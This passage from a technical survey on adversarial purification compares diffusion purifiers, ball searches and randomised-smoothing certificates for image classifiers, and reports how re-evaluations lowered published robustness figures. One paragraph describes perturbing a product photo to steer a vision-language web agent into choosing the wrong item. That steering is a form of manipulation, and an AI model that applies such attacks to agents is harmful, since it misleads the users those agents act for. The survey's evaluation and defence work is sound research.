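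It repeats this at 232 noise levels, which fall from 50 to 0.01 on a scale where pixels run from 0 to 1. Each level requires two gradients, each computed with four noise draws, so purifying one image requires 1,856 forward and backward passes through the diffusion network. *PurSAMERE* does not report how long this takes.

A theorem supports the method in an idealised case. If the learned score function is piecewise linear and the log-density is strongly concave around a peak, the minimum of R in that region approaches the peak as the noise shrinks. The theorem covers R without the sharpness step and does not show that the image at the peak has the right label.

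### A purifier without random numbers

The search estimates R from random noise, but *PurSAMERE* draws the noise from fixed seeds, so the same image always gives the same result. The attacker knows the seeds, so doesn't need EOT. This makes the defence easier to evaluate, because its accuracy can't depend on the attacker failing to guess a random draw. Some purifiers do depend on that. *PurSAMERE* cites earlier tests in which the best of four diffusion purifiers kept only 39.2% accuracy once the attacker knew its random numbers.

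*PurSAMERE* averaged 66.23% accuracy under the 200-step BPDA attacks described earlier, on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with L_infinity, L_1 and L_2 budgets of 8/255, 12 and 1. This average describes an attacker who picks a norm at random. An attacker who can choose the norm for each image would reduce accuracy to at most 63.9%, the result for L_2 alone, and probably lower.

*PurSAMERE* compares its 66.23% with averages of 44% to 54% for three other diffusion purifiers. It takes those averages from *ADBM* and labels the attack as BPDA, but *ADBM* used PGD with full gradients and EOT on 512 images. If the other purifiers were attacked with more exact gradients than *PurSAMERE* was, the comparison favours *PurSAMERE*.

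### What the approximate gradients leave untested

All of *PurSAMERE*'s adaptive attacks treat the purifier as the identity when computing gradients. This approximation is nearly exact for a purifier that takes a few sign steps of fixed size, but *PurSAMERE* takes 232 steps whose lengths and directions vary with the received image. If the search always reached the same density peak from any nearby starting image, the attacker would have to find where the search switches to another peak, and the classifier's gradient at the purified image contains no information about where that is.

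Other diffusion purifiers give conflicting evidence about how much the choice of attack gradients matters. Exact gradients lowered the accuracy of Chen and colleagues' one-step search by less than half a point. ScoreOpt lost at least 15 points when Zhang and colleagues computed the attack's gradients through a single denoising step instead of the identity. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) attacked another purifier, GDMP, with gradients from a simplified version of its denoising process. Accuracy fell to 24.1%, 51.5 points below the published figure under BPDA. Even a 15-point drop would put *PurSAMERE* at about 53% under L_infinity attacks, well behind adversarial training.

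*PurSAMERE* also reports no results for several attacks that Croce and colleagues recommend: averaging gradients over the intermediate images of the search, transferring attacks from a version with fewer noise levels, and label-only attacks such as RayS. Exact gradients through all 232 steps would take a lot of computation, but checkpointing could keep the memory manageable. Because the seeds are fixed, each attack step needs only one run. The paper dates from February 2026, and nobody outside the original group appears to have published such a test.

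## Does purification work better without the ball?

Several purifiers control the purified image without a hard limit on distance. Defense-GAN restricts the purified image to what a generator can produce. ADP and DiffPure add a chosen amount of noise and then remove it. Guided diffusion adds a penalty for moving away from the received image.

### Choosing among a generator's images

Defense-GAN uses a generator G, a network that turns a short list of random numbers u into a realistic image G(u). For a received image z, it solves

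minimise ‖G(u) − z‖₂² over all u, then return the label f(G(u))

A ball search looks for the cleanest image within a fixed distance of z. Defense-GAN instead treats every image that the generator can produce as clean and looks for the one nearest to z. It returns that image even if it is far from z.

The defence assumes that the classifier labels the generator's images correctly. Athalye and colleagues showed that this is false by finding generator outputs that looked like the clean image but got the wrong label. A perfect search would return such an image unchanged, since its distance to itself is zero.

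Defense-GAN's search uses gradient descent and often misses the nearest image, so these examples did not reliably remain adversarial after it. Athalye and colleagues therefore used BPDA to attack the actual search, and succeeded 45% of the time on MNIST. The remaining 55% accuracy depends partly on the search's errors, so improving the search would make the original attack work better.

### Noise in place of a radius

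Yoon, Hwang and Lee introduced ADP in 2021. It adds random noise to the received image, then takes steps along a learned score function towards more likely images. It repeats this several times and combines the predictions. Its published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 69.7% at 8/255, which Croce and colleagues reduced to 33.7%. A separate re-test by Lee and Kim, *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, reports 33.5%.

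DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, uses a full diffusion model. It has two stages:

1. Shrink the image slightly and add noise up to a chosen level t*, written as a fraction of the noise that would turn the image into pure static.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from that level, removing a little noise at each step, and classify the result.

The noise level serves much the same purpose as the radius in a ball search. In the earlier one-dimensional example, class A clusters around −1 and class B around +1, an attacker has moved a B image to 0.5, and the classifier labels everything below 0.6 as A. Suppose the diffusion model is perfect. With noise of standard deviation 0.05, the purified image ends up around 0.6 and gets the wrong label about half the time. With noise of 0.2, it ends up around 0.9 and gets the right label about 99% of the time. With noise of 1, so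 little of the received image remains that the purified image ends up near A 46% of the time. Even a clean B image would change class 31% of the time.

Too little noise leaves the attack in place and too much replaces the image, as with a radius that is too small or too large. But a radius limits how far every output can be from the input, while the noise level only affects how likely large changes are.

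Lee and Kim measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 by varying the number of noise steps from 30 to 300, out of the 1,000 that turn an image into pure noise. Clean accuracy fell continuously as the noise increased. Robust accuracy rose until about 200 steps and then fell. *DiffAttack* (2023) likewise found that a moderate amount of noise gives the most robustness.

DiffPure's usual setting against L_infinity attacks on CIFAR-10 is t* = 0.1, or 100 steps. With the standard noise schedule, this adds noise with a standard deviation of about 43 brightness levels per pixel, while the attack changes each pixel by at most 8. Someone who knew the attack's direction could still easily tell a noisy attacked image from a noisy clean one, because the attack is spread over 3,072 pixel values. On a scale from 0 to 1, its L_2 length can reach 1.74, while the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.17 in any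 one direction. At that length, the two noisy images are about ten standard deviations apart. DiffPure works to the extent that the denoising network doesn't respond to the attack's direction, and an adaptive attacker looks for directions that it does respond to.

### A penalty for leaving the input

Guided diffusion is meant to preserve more of the image. GDMP, the best-known version, removes noise as DiffPure does. At each step, though, it also moves the image slightly towards a noisy copy of the received image. It uses less noise than DiffPure (t* = 0.036 on CIFAR-10, in one re-test) and repeats the whole process four times.

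This acts as a penalty on distance, like the one Zhang and colleagues tried in ScoreOpt. If the purifier minimises S(x*) + λ‖x* − z‖₂², the image stops moving where the slope of the score equals 2λ times the distance moved. With λ = 1, a constant slope of 0.2 moves a pixel by 0.1, and a slope of 2 moves it by 1. A search in a ball of radius 0.5 would move the pixel by 0.5 in both cases.

A distance penalty works like a ball, because the image that minimises the penalised score also has the best score within a ball whose radius is its distance from the received image. That radius depends on the received image, which the attacker controls. If the attacker finds a misclassified image where the score is nearly flat, the purifier will barely move it.

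The penalty also has to measure distance from the attacked image, because the defender doesn't have the clean one, so the guidance can restore part of the attack. Lee and Kim tested GDMP without guidance and with guidance based on two distance measures, mean squared error (MSE) and SSIM, which compares brightness, contrast and local structure. The attacks had an L_infinity budget of 8/255.

| Guidance | Clean images | BPDA | PGD through the purifier |
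|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| MSE | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Guidance raised clean accuracy by up to 6 points but lowered robust accuracy by up to 32. None of this drop appears in the BPDA results, so a developer who relied on them would have chosen SSIM, the weakest of the three.

### What the extra freedom gains and costs

The main advantage of a purifier without a ball is that it can undo large perturbations. The clearest example comes from a study of web agents, which are programs that look at a screenshot and choose what to click. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads images and text. The agent saw a shop page with five products, and the attacker altered the photograph of one wrong product by up to 64/255 so that the agent would pick it.

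An L_infinity search would need a radius of 64/255 to guarantee that its ball contained the clean photograph, which is twice the distance that is enough to blend one CIFAR-10 class into another. A diffusion purifier with four network evaluations kept accuracy at 85.0% on 60 attacked pages and lowered clean accuracy by 3 points. Lin and colleagues also tested simple changes such as JPEG compression, added noise and coarser colours, which kept accuracy at 40.0% at most when limited to the same drop in clean accuracy. The purifier added more noise where the model's attention was highest, but using two noise levels in this way was no better than using one for the whole page.

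The attacker in this comparison knew the agent's model but not the purifier, so the 85.0% is comparable to the transfer results of earlier purifiers, many of which later failed. It also comes from 60 pages, which gives a 95% interval of 76.7% to 92.5%.

Removing the ball also removes the need to choose a norm in principle, but in practice the choice of noise level still depends partly on the attack's norm. The standard noise level for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 is 0.1 against L_infinity attacks and 0.075 against L_2 attacks, so a defender who doesn't know which attack is coming has to pick one.

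The clearest drawback is that the purifier may change what the image shows. In *DiffHammer* (2024), Wang, Fu and colleagues ran DiffPure on unattacked CIFAR-100 images, and the classifier then labelled only 53.2% correctly. Telling 100 classes apart takes fine detail, and the noise DiffPure adds destroys some of it. Text is also easily damaged. When Lin and colleagues shrank photographs to 256 by 256 pixels to suit the diffusion model, as earlier purifiers do, the agent lost 35.7 points of accuracy on questions about text in the photographs. It lost 4.0 points when they purified overlapping tiles at full resolution.

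The result also depends on the diffusion model's training data. In *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, Du, Hill and Cai (2026) protected a CIFAR-10 classifier with a diffusion model trained on photographs of food. Clean accuracy was still 82.8%, but robust accuracy was 7.7%, compared with 35.5% when a similar diffusion model was trained on CIFAR-10. A ball search guided by a diffusion model would presumably have the same problem.

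Sampling also takes time. The 200-step version of the purifier for web agents took 46 seconds per run on a shop page, while the four-evaluation version took about 1 second and reduced clean accuracy by the same amount.

Finally, these purifiers are random, so the same image can get different labels on different runs. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker who needs only one success, for example to log in to an account, can submit the same image repeatedly. An image that fools the system in 10% of runs has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, chance of fooling it at least once in ten. Under their attack at 8/255, the classifier with DiffPure was right in 42.5% of individual runs, but only 22.7% of images were classified correctly in all ten. On clean images, those figures were 91.0% and 76.6%.

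A defender can reduce this risk by averaging many runs for each image. Du and colleagues found that averaging 50 runs raised DiffPure's clean accuracy from 89.0% to 93.3% but lowered its robust accuracy from 45.7% to 42.8%. Robust accuracy fell because images that are usually misclassified after a single run are nearly always misclassified after averaging. Averaging 50 runs also multiplies the already long running time by 50.

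### How the robustness estimates fell

DiffPure's published robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 70.6% at 8/255. This was measured using AutoAttack with gradients from the adjoint solver that Yeh and colleagues later found to be imprecise. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that later experiments found that the gains from diffusion purifiers had been overestimated.

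Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint solver with a shortened purifier that removes the same total noise in fewer steps. Ordinary backpropagation through the shortened purifier fits in memory, and the attacker uses the resulting gradients against the full purifier. Under PGD with 200 steps and 20 random draws per step, DiffPure's accuracy fell from 74.4% with the adjoint solver's gradients to 46.8% with the new ones. AutoAttack with the new gradients left accuracy at 63.6%, so an evaluation that used only this standard test would have missed 17 points of the drop.

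*ADBM* then computed the full gradient by checkpointing and reported 45.8%. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also used exact gradients with PGD and attributed most of these purifiers' robustness to randomness.

Du and colleagues used the same approach on 510 CIFAR-10 images. On those images, DiffPure's accuracy, averaged over 50 runs per image, was 86.1% under BPDA and 41.8% under PGD with exact gradients. On 100 ImageNet images at 4/255, accuracy under exact gradients was 22% with one classifier and 34% with another, compared with published figures of 40.9% and 44.4%.

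| Source | How the attacker obtained gradients | DiffPure at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original evaluation | Adjoint solver | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened purifier | 46.8% |
| *ADBM* | Exact | 45.8% |
| Du and colleagues | Exact | 41.8% |

Nearly all of the drop came from abandoning the adjoint solver. The later tests' results differ by only a few points, even though the tests used different image samples and ways of counting. This suggests that DiffPure's accuracy under ordinary gradient attacks is between 40% and 50%, well above the 0% of an undefended classifier but far below the 73.7% that adversarial training has reached.

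Accuracy dropped more for a purifier guided by an energy-based model, which assigns lower numbers to more likely images. The purifier takes 1,500 noisy steps towards lower values. Its published accuracy was 54.9% under BPDA. Du and colleagues reduced this to 6.1%, but they did so with a new energy model, which they trained with smoother internal functions to get usable gradients. They did not show a similar drop for the original network, which kept 53.5% accuracy in their BPDA test.

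Even with better gradients, averaging over random runs can mislead the attacker when the runs' gradients point in opposite directions. Suppose raising a pixel would help make the classifier fail on three runs, each with a gradient of +1, but a fourth run has a gradient of −4. The average is −0.25, so the attacker lowers the pixel, which helps the attack on one run and hurts it on three. Wang and colleagues therefore estimate which runs share a weakness and give those runs more weight. They also pass the combined gradient back through only one representative run, which avoids most of the computation. With a larger classifier than the one in the table, DiffPure had 52.7% accuracy under ordinary PGD with averaging and 42.5% under their attack, which usually got close to its best result within 10 to 30 steps.

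Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. An attack that stops at the first wrong label may have found an unlucky run of the purifier instead of a reliably adversarial image. When Du and colleagues ran the *DiffAttack* code, saved the attacked images and purified each one 50 times, accuracy was 61.6%, compared with 46.9% in the original report.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2025) argues that diffusion purification fails once the tests account for inaccurate gradients and repeated submissions. In its theoretical explanation, a gradient attack on the whole system effectively targets the diffusion model, which then produces adversarial images itself. This removes the reason to trust a diffusion model's output, much as the adversarial examples among the generator's images did for Defense-GAN.

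*DiffBreak* also introduces an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and limits them by a measure of visual similarity. In the tests reported in *TARO*, this attack reduced a version of DiffPure to 0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The perturbations have no fixed L_p bound, so this result can't be compared with the figures at 8/255. Still, purifiers that don't assume an L_p ball are supposed to be better at resisting attacks outside it.

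### Attacks that transfer between purifiers

A defender might keep the choice of purifier secret or switch between several. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tests this defense against an attacker who has full access to one purifier but no access to the one the defender uses. The attacker ran PGD through a fast diffusion purifier, averaging over random runs, and submitted the resulting images to eight other purifiers. Three were simple methods (a mean filter, added noise with smoothing, and JPEG), and five were diffusion purifiers, including DiffPure.

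With an L_infinity budget of 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average. The test counted only images that all the systems had labelled correctly before the attack, so errors on clean images did not inflate the figure. The attacker's system and the target used the same classifier, though, so the result shows that hiding the purifier gives little protection when the attacker knows the classifier. The attack might not work if the classifier were also secret.

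Attacks computed on weaker substitute purifiers transferred poorly to the diffusion purifiers, so an attacker needs a reasonably strong substitute, but these are publicly available. None of the eight target purifiers searches an L_p ball, so it remains unclear whether the same attacks would work against one that does.

### The defenders' replies

Lee and Kim used their findings to build a stronger attack and a stronger purifier. The purifier processes the image eight times, starting with small amounts of noise and ending with larger ones, and combines ten such runs. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 55.8%, 9 points above DiffPure's but below the 66.0% of an adversarially trained network of the same size. On ImageNet at 4/255 it reached 42.2%, compared with 39.1% for the best adversarially trained network in the test. However, the ImageNet attack used only 20 steps, a tenth of the number used on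 CIFAR-10.

*TARO* moves the received image towards a target built from two denoised versions, instead of sampling. Strong noise gives a coarse version that contains less of the attack, and weak noise gives a fine version that preserves more detail. If a pixel is 110 in the coarse version and 104 in the fine version, its target can be 110 + 1.5 × (104 − 110) = 101. *TARO* sets no hard limit on how far the purified image can be from the received one.

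Under PGD with an approximate gradient, this method had 88.3% accuracy at 8/255. Under AutoAttack through all the purifier's steps, tested on 128 images, its accuracy was 71.1%. ScoreOpt, the earlier method with a single noise level, scored 74.2% in the same test, a difference of four images. The advantage that *TARO* reports under PGD therefore did not appear under this attack. The same purifier also had only 69.2% accuracy under PGD with an L_2 budget of 0.5, although every other defence in the comparison did better under L_2 than under L_infinity, so the L_infinity PGD attack may have been too weak.

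Adding a learned model of typical attacks raised accuracy in the AutoAttack test to 87.5%. This version also reached 90.1% on 64 images against the low-frequency attack from *DiffBreak*. However, it needs examples of attacks for training, and one of the usual arguments for purification is that it doesn't need them.

Compression can also purify an image without a ball. JPEG represents each small block of an image as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the strength of each pattern. If it rounds to the nearest multiple of 20, a pattern with strength 41 is stored as 40. An attack that raises the strength to 47 leaves the stored value at 40, but one that raises it to 51 changes the stored value to 60. An attacker who knows how JPEG rounds can aim for changes just large enough to alter the stored value.

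Earlier tests cited by Lin and colleagues found that JPEG compression lowered the success rate of attacks on the same kind of web agent from 93.3% to 21.6%. Attacks designed to pass through JPEG succeeded 53.3% of the time, so compression lost much of its benefit against an informed attacker but kept some. In Lin and colleagues' own tests on photographs containing text, accuracy under a strong JPEG setting was 70.6% when the attacker had prepared only for weaker compression. It fell to 58.5% when the attacker, without knowing the exact setting, had prepared for a range that included it.

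### Bounded and unbounded purifiers under the same attack

Wang and colleagues come closest to a direct comparison. They attacked DiffPure, GDMP and the L_infinity search of Chen and colleagues, each protecting an ordinary classifier. The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs per image under their strongest attack.

| Test | DiffPure (noise level) | GDMP (noise and penalty) | Search in a ball |
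|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L_infinity 8/255 | 42.5% | 41.6% | 16.2% |
| CIFAR-10, L_2 0.5 | 74.5% | 78.8% | 68.5% |
| Ten ImageNet classes, L_infinity 4/255 | 38.4% | 34.0% | 26.3% |
| CIFAR-100, L_infinity 4/255 | 27.8% | 37.6% | 41.1% |

The ball search did worst in three of the four tests, by a wide margin on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Its 16.2% is far below the 71.7% that Chen and colleagues measured for the same search with an ordinary classifier. They had compared BPDA with exact gradients only for a one-step search. For the full five steps, Wang and colleagues found 55.3% under BPDA and 18.0% under PGD with exact gradients, so BPDA was a poor attack on the longer search.

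This re-test doesn't cover Chen and colleagues' complete defence, which combines the search with a diffusion classifier. Wang and colleagues conjecture that the classifier supplies most of the defence's robustness. But Chen and colleagues measured only 35.9% for the classifier alone, so neither part seems to explain the published 75.7% to 80.1% by itself.

On CIFAR-100 the order is reversed, partly because the ball search damages clean images less, leaving 68.1% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for GDMP and 53.2% for DiffPure. Under attack, the ball search and GDMP both kept about 60% of their clean accuracy. The CIFAR-100 test is also fairer in one respect, because all three purifiers used the same type of diffusion model. On CIFAR-10 the ball search used a different type from the other two.

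Purifying within a ball may also do less harm to a classifier that is already robust. Wang and colleagues tested two adversarially trained networks with 60.0% and 53.1% robust accuracy. Under the worst of four attacks, DiffPure lowered these figures to 51.8% and 49.3%, while the ball search lowered the first to 56.5% and left the second unchanged. Lee and Kim also found that DiffPure reduced the robust accuracy of a stronger network, from 69.0% to 58.2% at its usual noise level and to 53.0% with 200 noise steps. No combination of purifier and robust classifier in these two studies beat the classifier alone.

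The methods in all of these comparisons differ in more than whether they use the ball. DiffPure samples an image, while the ball search minimises a denoising error, and the two use different noise levels and numbers of steps. Isolating the ball's effect would require running the same search with and without projection onto the ball, and attacking both versions with exact gradients. Chen and colleagues came closest when they varied the radius of their search, but no one had yet attacked the full search with exact gradients.

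## Could a search within the ball ever guarantee the right answer?

Attacks can only give an upper bound on robust accuracy. A guarantee requires a proof that covers every image the attacker could send, including those that no known attack finds.

### Purifier and classifier as one classifier

The purifier acts after the attacker has committed to an image z, but this doesn't help the defender if the attacker can predict the result. A purifier g that uses no random numbers always returns the same image for z, so the whole system is a fixed function that gives z the label f(g(z)). A white-box attacker, as in the re-tests by Croce and colleagues, can compute this function before choosing z, so the task is the same as against any other classifier.

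Purifiers can still be useful, because f(g(z)) is a different function from f(z) and may have a better decision boundary, although the anti-adversary's boundary is the same as f's. But moving after the attacker can't guarantee the right answer. A classifier that searches at test time needs the same kind of proof as any other classifier.

### What the search has to achieve

The system withstands every attack on a clean image x with label y exactly when

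f(g(z)) = y for all images z with ‖z − x‖_p ≤ ε_a

The purifier must map every image in the attack ball into the region that the classifier labels correctly. The purified images don't have to be close to x or probable, and they can differ from one z to the next.

The purification radius ε_d doesn't appear in this condition because it only limits which images g can return. If some z in the attack ball has no correctly labelled image within ε_d, no search can correct its label. If ε_d is at least ε_a and the classifier labels x correctly, the ball around z always contains a correctly labelled image, and whether g returns one depends entirely on the score and the solver.

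The search radius alone guarantees the right answer only if the classifier is correct everywhere within ε_a + ε_d of x, because the purified image is never farther than that from x. But such a classifier already withstands the attack without purification, so the guarantee means only that the purifier does no harm.

### When two classes are too close

Suppose two clean images of different classes are at most 2ε_a apart. Their midpoint is within ε_a of both, so an attacker can turn either image into it. The defender receives the same image in both cases, so a deterministic system gives it the same label, which is wrong for one of the two originals. A randomized system has the same problem. If it labels the midpoint as the first class 70% of the time, it is right about the second image at most 30% of the time.

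Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how close the classes in real datasets come under the L_infinity norm. The closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart, or 54 brightness levels. With a budget of 8/255, the limit applies only to pairs within 16 levels, so it rules out nothing on this dataset. In SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the smallest distance is 24 levels once three duplicated or very noisy images are removed from the 73,257 used for training. On MNIST it is 0.737, so the limit applies with an attack budget of 0.4 but not with one of 0.3.

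These distances describe only images in the datasets. The human study by Bartoldson and colleagues showed that a change of 8 levels can alter what people see.

Yang and colleagues also prove that well-separated classes make a perfectly robust classifier possible. If images of different classes are always more than 2ε_a apart, the classifier can give z the class of the nearest possible clean image. This is correct because the original x is at most ε_a from z, while every image of another class is more than ε_a away. But building this classifier requires knowing every image that could belong to each class, which a training set doesn't provide.

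### A score that would be enough

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that a ball search can guarantee the right label if its score comes from a good enough detector. The detector here is a classifier that may also reject an image. Suppose it labels the clean image x correctly, and for every image within 2ε_a of x it either gives the right label or rejects the image. The defence then works as follows:

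1. If the detector accepts the received image z, return its label.
2. Otherwise, search the ball of radius ε_a around z for any image that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

The search always has something to find, because x is in the ball and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is within ε_a of z, and so within 2ε_a of x. The detector correctly labels every image it accepts within that distance of x, so the answer is right whichever accepted image the search returns. Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect errors up to a certain size can correct errors half as large.

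A likelihood score does not guarantee the right answer, because a probable image can have the wrong label. With the detector, the score is 0 for accepted images and 1 for rejected ones.

Two obstacles keep this construction from being a practical defence. For a neural network, an exact search of the ball is intractable, and a local search may miss every acceptable image. The system could detect that failure and decline to answer, whereas a likelihood search that gets stuck still returns an image. The detector is also very hard to build, and to protect against attacks of 8/255, it has to work for changes of up to 16/255.

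Tramèr uses the theorem to cast doubt on published detectors. A detector that is 90% robust at 8/255 would imply a classifier that is 90% robust at 4/255, though possibly a very slow one. The best known classifier trained without extra data was about 79% robust at 4/255. Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time.

The theorem also has a converse. Given a classifier that is robust within ε_a, a defender can build a detector that is robust within 2ε_a by rejecting z whenever the classifier gives a different label to some image within ε_a of it. Using this detector in the search gives a classifier that is robust within ε_a, the same robustness the defender started with. The search therefore converts a detector's robustness into a classifier's and doesn't create any.

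### Why a small change can redirect the search

Without such a detector, a proof has to account for how the purified image changes as the attacker varies z. This is difficult because a small change in the received image can sharply change which image in the ball scores best. Suppose an image is a single pixel and the purification radius is 20 levels. The score is low at 90, which is typical of class A, slightly lower at 130, which is typical of class B, and high everywhere else. If the received value is 109, the ball runs from 89 to 129, and the search returns 90. If it is 110, the ball runs from 90 to 130, and the search returns 130. A change of one level moves the output by 40 levels and into another class. If pixels could take fractional values, a change from 109.999 to 110 would do the same.

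The output of a local search can also jump, because two neighbouring starting points may lie on opposite sides of a ridge and lead to different minima. A jump is harmless if the classifier gives both outputs the same label, but it rules out one of the simplest kinds of certificate (a certificate is a proof that no attack up to a given size changes the label).

This kind of certificate uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how fast the classifier's scores can change with the image. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such methods, gives the certified radius for an L_2 attack as the top class's lead divided by L√2. With a lead of 0.7 and L = 1, no attack shorter than about 0.49 can change the label. The formula doesn't apply to a function that jumps, because such a function has no finite L.

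Networks with a known L have become much larger. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained some with 1 to 2 billion parameters and improved certified accuracy on ImageNet over earlier networks of this type. If a purifier that jumps were placed before such a network, the network's certificate would protect the system only where it covered the full distance ε_a + ε_d.

### Averaging over noise

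The defender can smooth out the jumps by adding random noise to the pixel before the search. If the noise has a standard deviation of 20 levels, the noisy value falls below 110, where the output jumped, 52% of the time for a received value of 109 and 50% for 110. The label for a single noisy copy can still jump, but the probability of each label changes only slightly.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, turn this into a certificate. Their method makes many copies of the received image, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each one, classifies the copies with a base classifier and returns the most common label. Let p_A be the probability of the most common label and p_B that of the runner-up. Then no change with an L_2 length below

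R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) is −1.28. With σ = 0.25, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32.

The proof uses the base classifier that the attack would harm most. With two classes, this classifier has a straight boundary perpendicular to the attack. An attack of length 0.2 shifts the noisy copies by 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 standard deviations, which lowers the winner's probability from 90% to 68% at worst. At length 0.32, the probability can fall to 50%, which ties the vote. Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius can be certified from p_A and p_B alone.

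The defender can't compute p_A exactly and has to estimate a lower limit from a sample of noisy copies, which caps the radius. If all of 10,000 copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p_A is at least 0.9993, which gives a radius of 3.2σ, or 0.8 when σ = 0.25. In the MNIST results of *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025), randomised smoothing with this much noise certifies 69.0% of images at a radius of 0.75 and none at 1.

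A certified label is stable but may still be wrong. If the attack is smaller than the certified radius of the received image, the system gives that image the same label it would have given the clean one. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Apart from a small chance of sampling error, this is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

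The theorem allows any base classifier, deterministic or random, so it could include a ball search. The system would add noise, purify each noisy copy within a ball, classify it and take the vote. But a small ball is of little use. With σ = 0.25, the noise typically changes each CIFAR-10 pixel by about 64 levels and has an L_2 length of about 14, so an L_infinity search of radius 16/255 or an L_2 search of radius 3 could remove only a small part of it.

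### Denoising before the vote

*Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a denoising network in front of an existing classifier so that the classifier itself doesn't need to handle the noise. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues use a publicly available diffusion model as the denoiser. They choose the diffusion step whose noise matches σ, add the noise, estimate the clean image in a single pass and classify it.

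A single denoising pass works better here than gradual denoising. Carlini and colleagues suggest that the model already has all the available information about the image at the first step, and that the noise added in later steps can only destroy some of that information. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) similarly finds that extra denoising steps make the output more variable and reduce clean accuracy.

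On 1,000 ImageNet images, Carlini and colleagues certified 71.1% accuracy at an L_2 radius of 0.5, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues. At the larger radius of 3, however, Carlini and colleagues certified 13.1%, while the best earlier method reached 23.4%.

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers*, replace the ordinary classifier with the diffusion classifier from their earlier ball-search defence. They first prove that this classifier has a Lipschitz constant of its own, because it averages its prediction errors over noise. The resulting certificate is weak, since its radius can never exceed 0.39 and averaged 0.156 in their tests.

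They therefore combine the classifier with randomised smoothing, so the classifier has to handle noisy images. Their new version estimates how probable the noisy image is under each class, instead of cleaning it first. The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at four L_2 radii. Each system could use a different noise level for each radius, so a single setting wouldn't achieve all the accuracies in a given row.

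| System | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised smoothing (Cohen and colleagues) | 61.0% | 43.0% | 32.0% | 22.0% |
| Trained denoiser (*Denoised Smoothing*) | 56.0% | 41.0% | 28.0% | 19.0% |
| Diffusion denoiser, fine-tuned classifier (Carlini and colleagues) | 79.3% | 65.5% | 48.7% | 35.5% |
| Diffusion classifier for noisy images (Chen and colleagues) | 82.2% | 70.7% | 54.5% | 38.2% |

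The last row comes from 512 images, so its figures have a margin of error of about 3 to 4 points. Chen and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies per image, a tenth of the usual number, which makes their certified radii smaller. Even so, certifying one image takes at least 100 million network evaluations. The diffusion denoiser processes 825 copies a second, so its 100,000 copies take about two minutes.

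These radii are too small for the standard L_infinity test, which needs an L_2 radius of 1.74. With σ = 0.5 and 10,000 copies, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only 1.6.

All of these certificates apply to a vote over noisy copies, not to a system that searches a ball around the received image and classifies the result once.

### A defender with limited moves

Smoothing does not limit how far the defender may move an image. Pal and Vidal (2020), in *A Game Theoretic Analysis of Additive Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, study a game in which the attacker and the defender each choose a change with an L_2 length of at most ε, and the system adds both to the image. The attacker wins if the label changes.

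They prove that two strategies form a Nash equilibrium, so neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. The attacker moves the image by the full distance ε straight towards the decision boundary. The defender chooses at random among the shifts that protect the most images. Always using the same shift from this set works equally well, so the defender gains nothing from randomness in this game.

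For example, suppose the boundary is at 0, ε is 1, and the two classes are at 0.5 and −2. The attacker can push an image from 0.5 across the boundary. If the defender adds 0.7 to every image, the classes move to 1.2 and −1.3, and the attacker can't push either across. If the second class were at −0.5 instead, no shift could protect both classes. They would be 1 apart, less than 2ε, so the two-class limit would apply.

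The theorem relies on strong assumptions:

- There are two classes, and the classifier labels every clean image correctly.
- The decision boundary is straight near each image.
- Both sides know each other's strategy and the distribution of images.
- They move at the same time, and the defender applies the same shift to every image.

The last assumption excludes every ball search, because the change a search makes depends on z. Wu and colleagues, who proposed hedge defence, consider the assumption too strict. Pal and Vidal justify it by pointing out that the defender doesn't know the original image or its label.

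They also tested the strategies on pairs of MNIST digits, where the shift raised average accuracy under the equilibrium attack from 53.3% to 71.2%. These figures come from a version of the classifier with a straightened boundary near each image, so they don't measure the real network's robustness.

### Certificates for the search itself

No published certificate appears to cover a search of an L_p ball around the received image. *TARO* offers no certified robustness, and the theorem in *PurSAMERE* covers where an idealised search ends, not the label it produces. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) perturbs the received image to get a stand-in for the clean one, but it does so to detect attacks rather than correct them.

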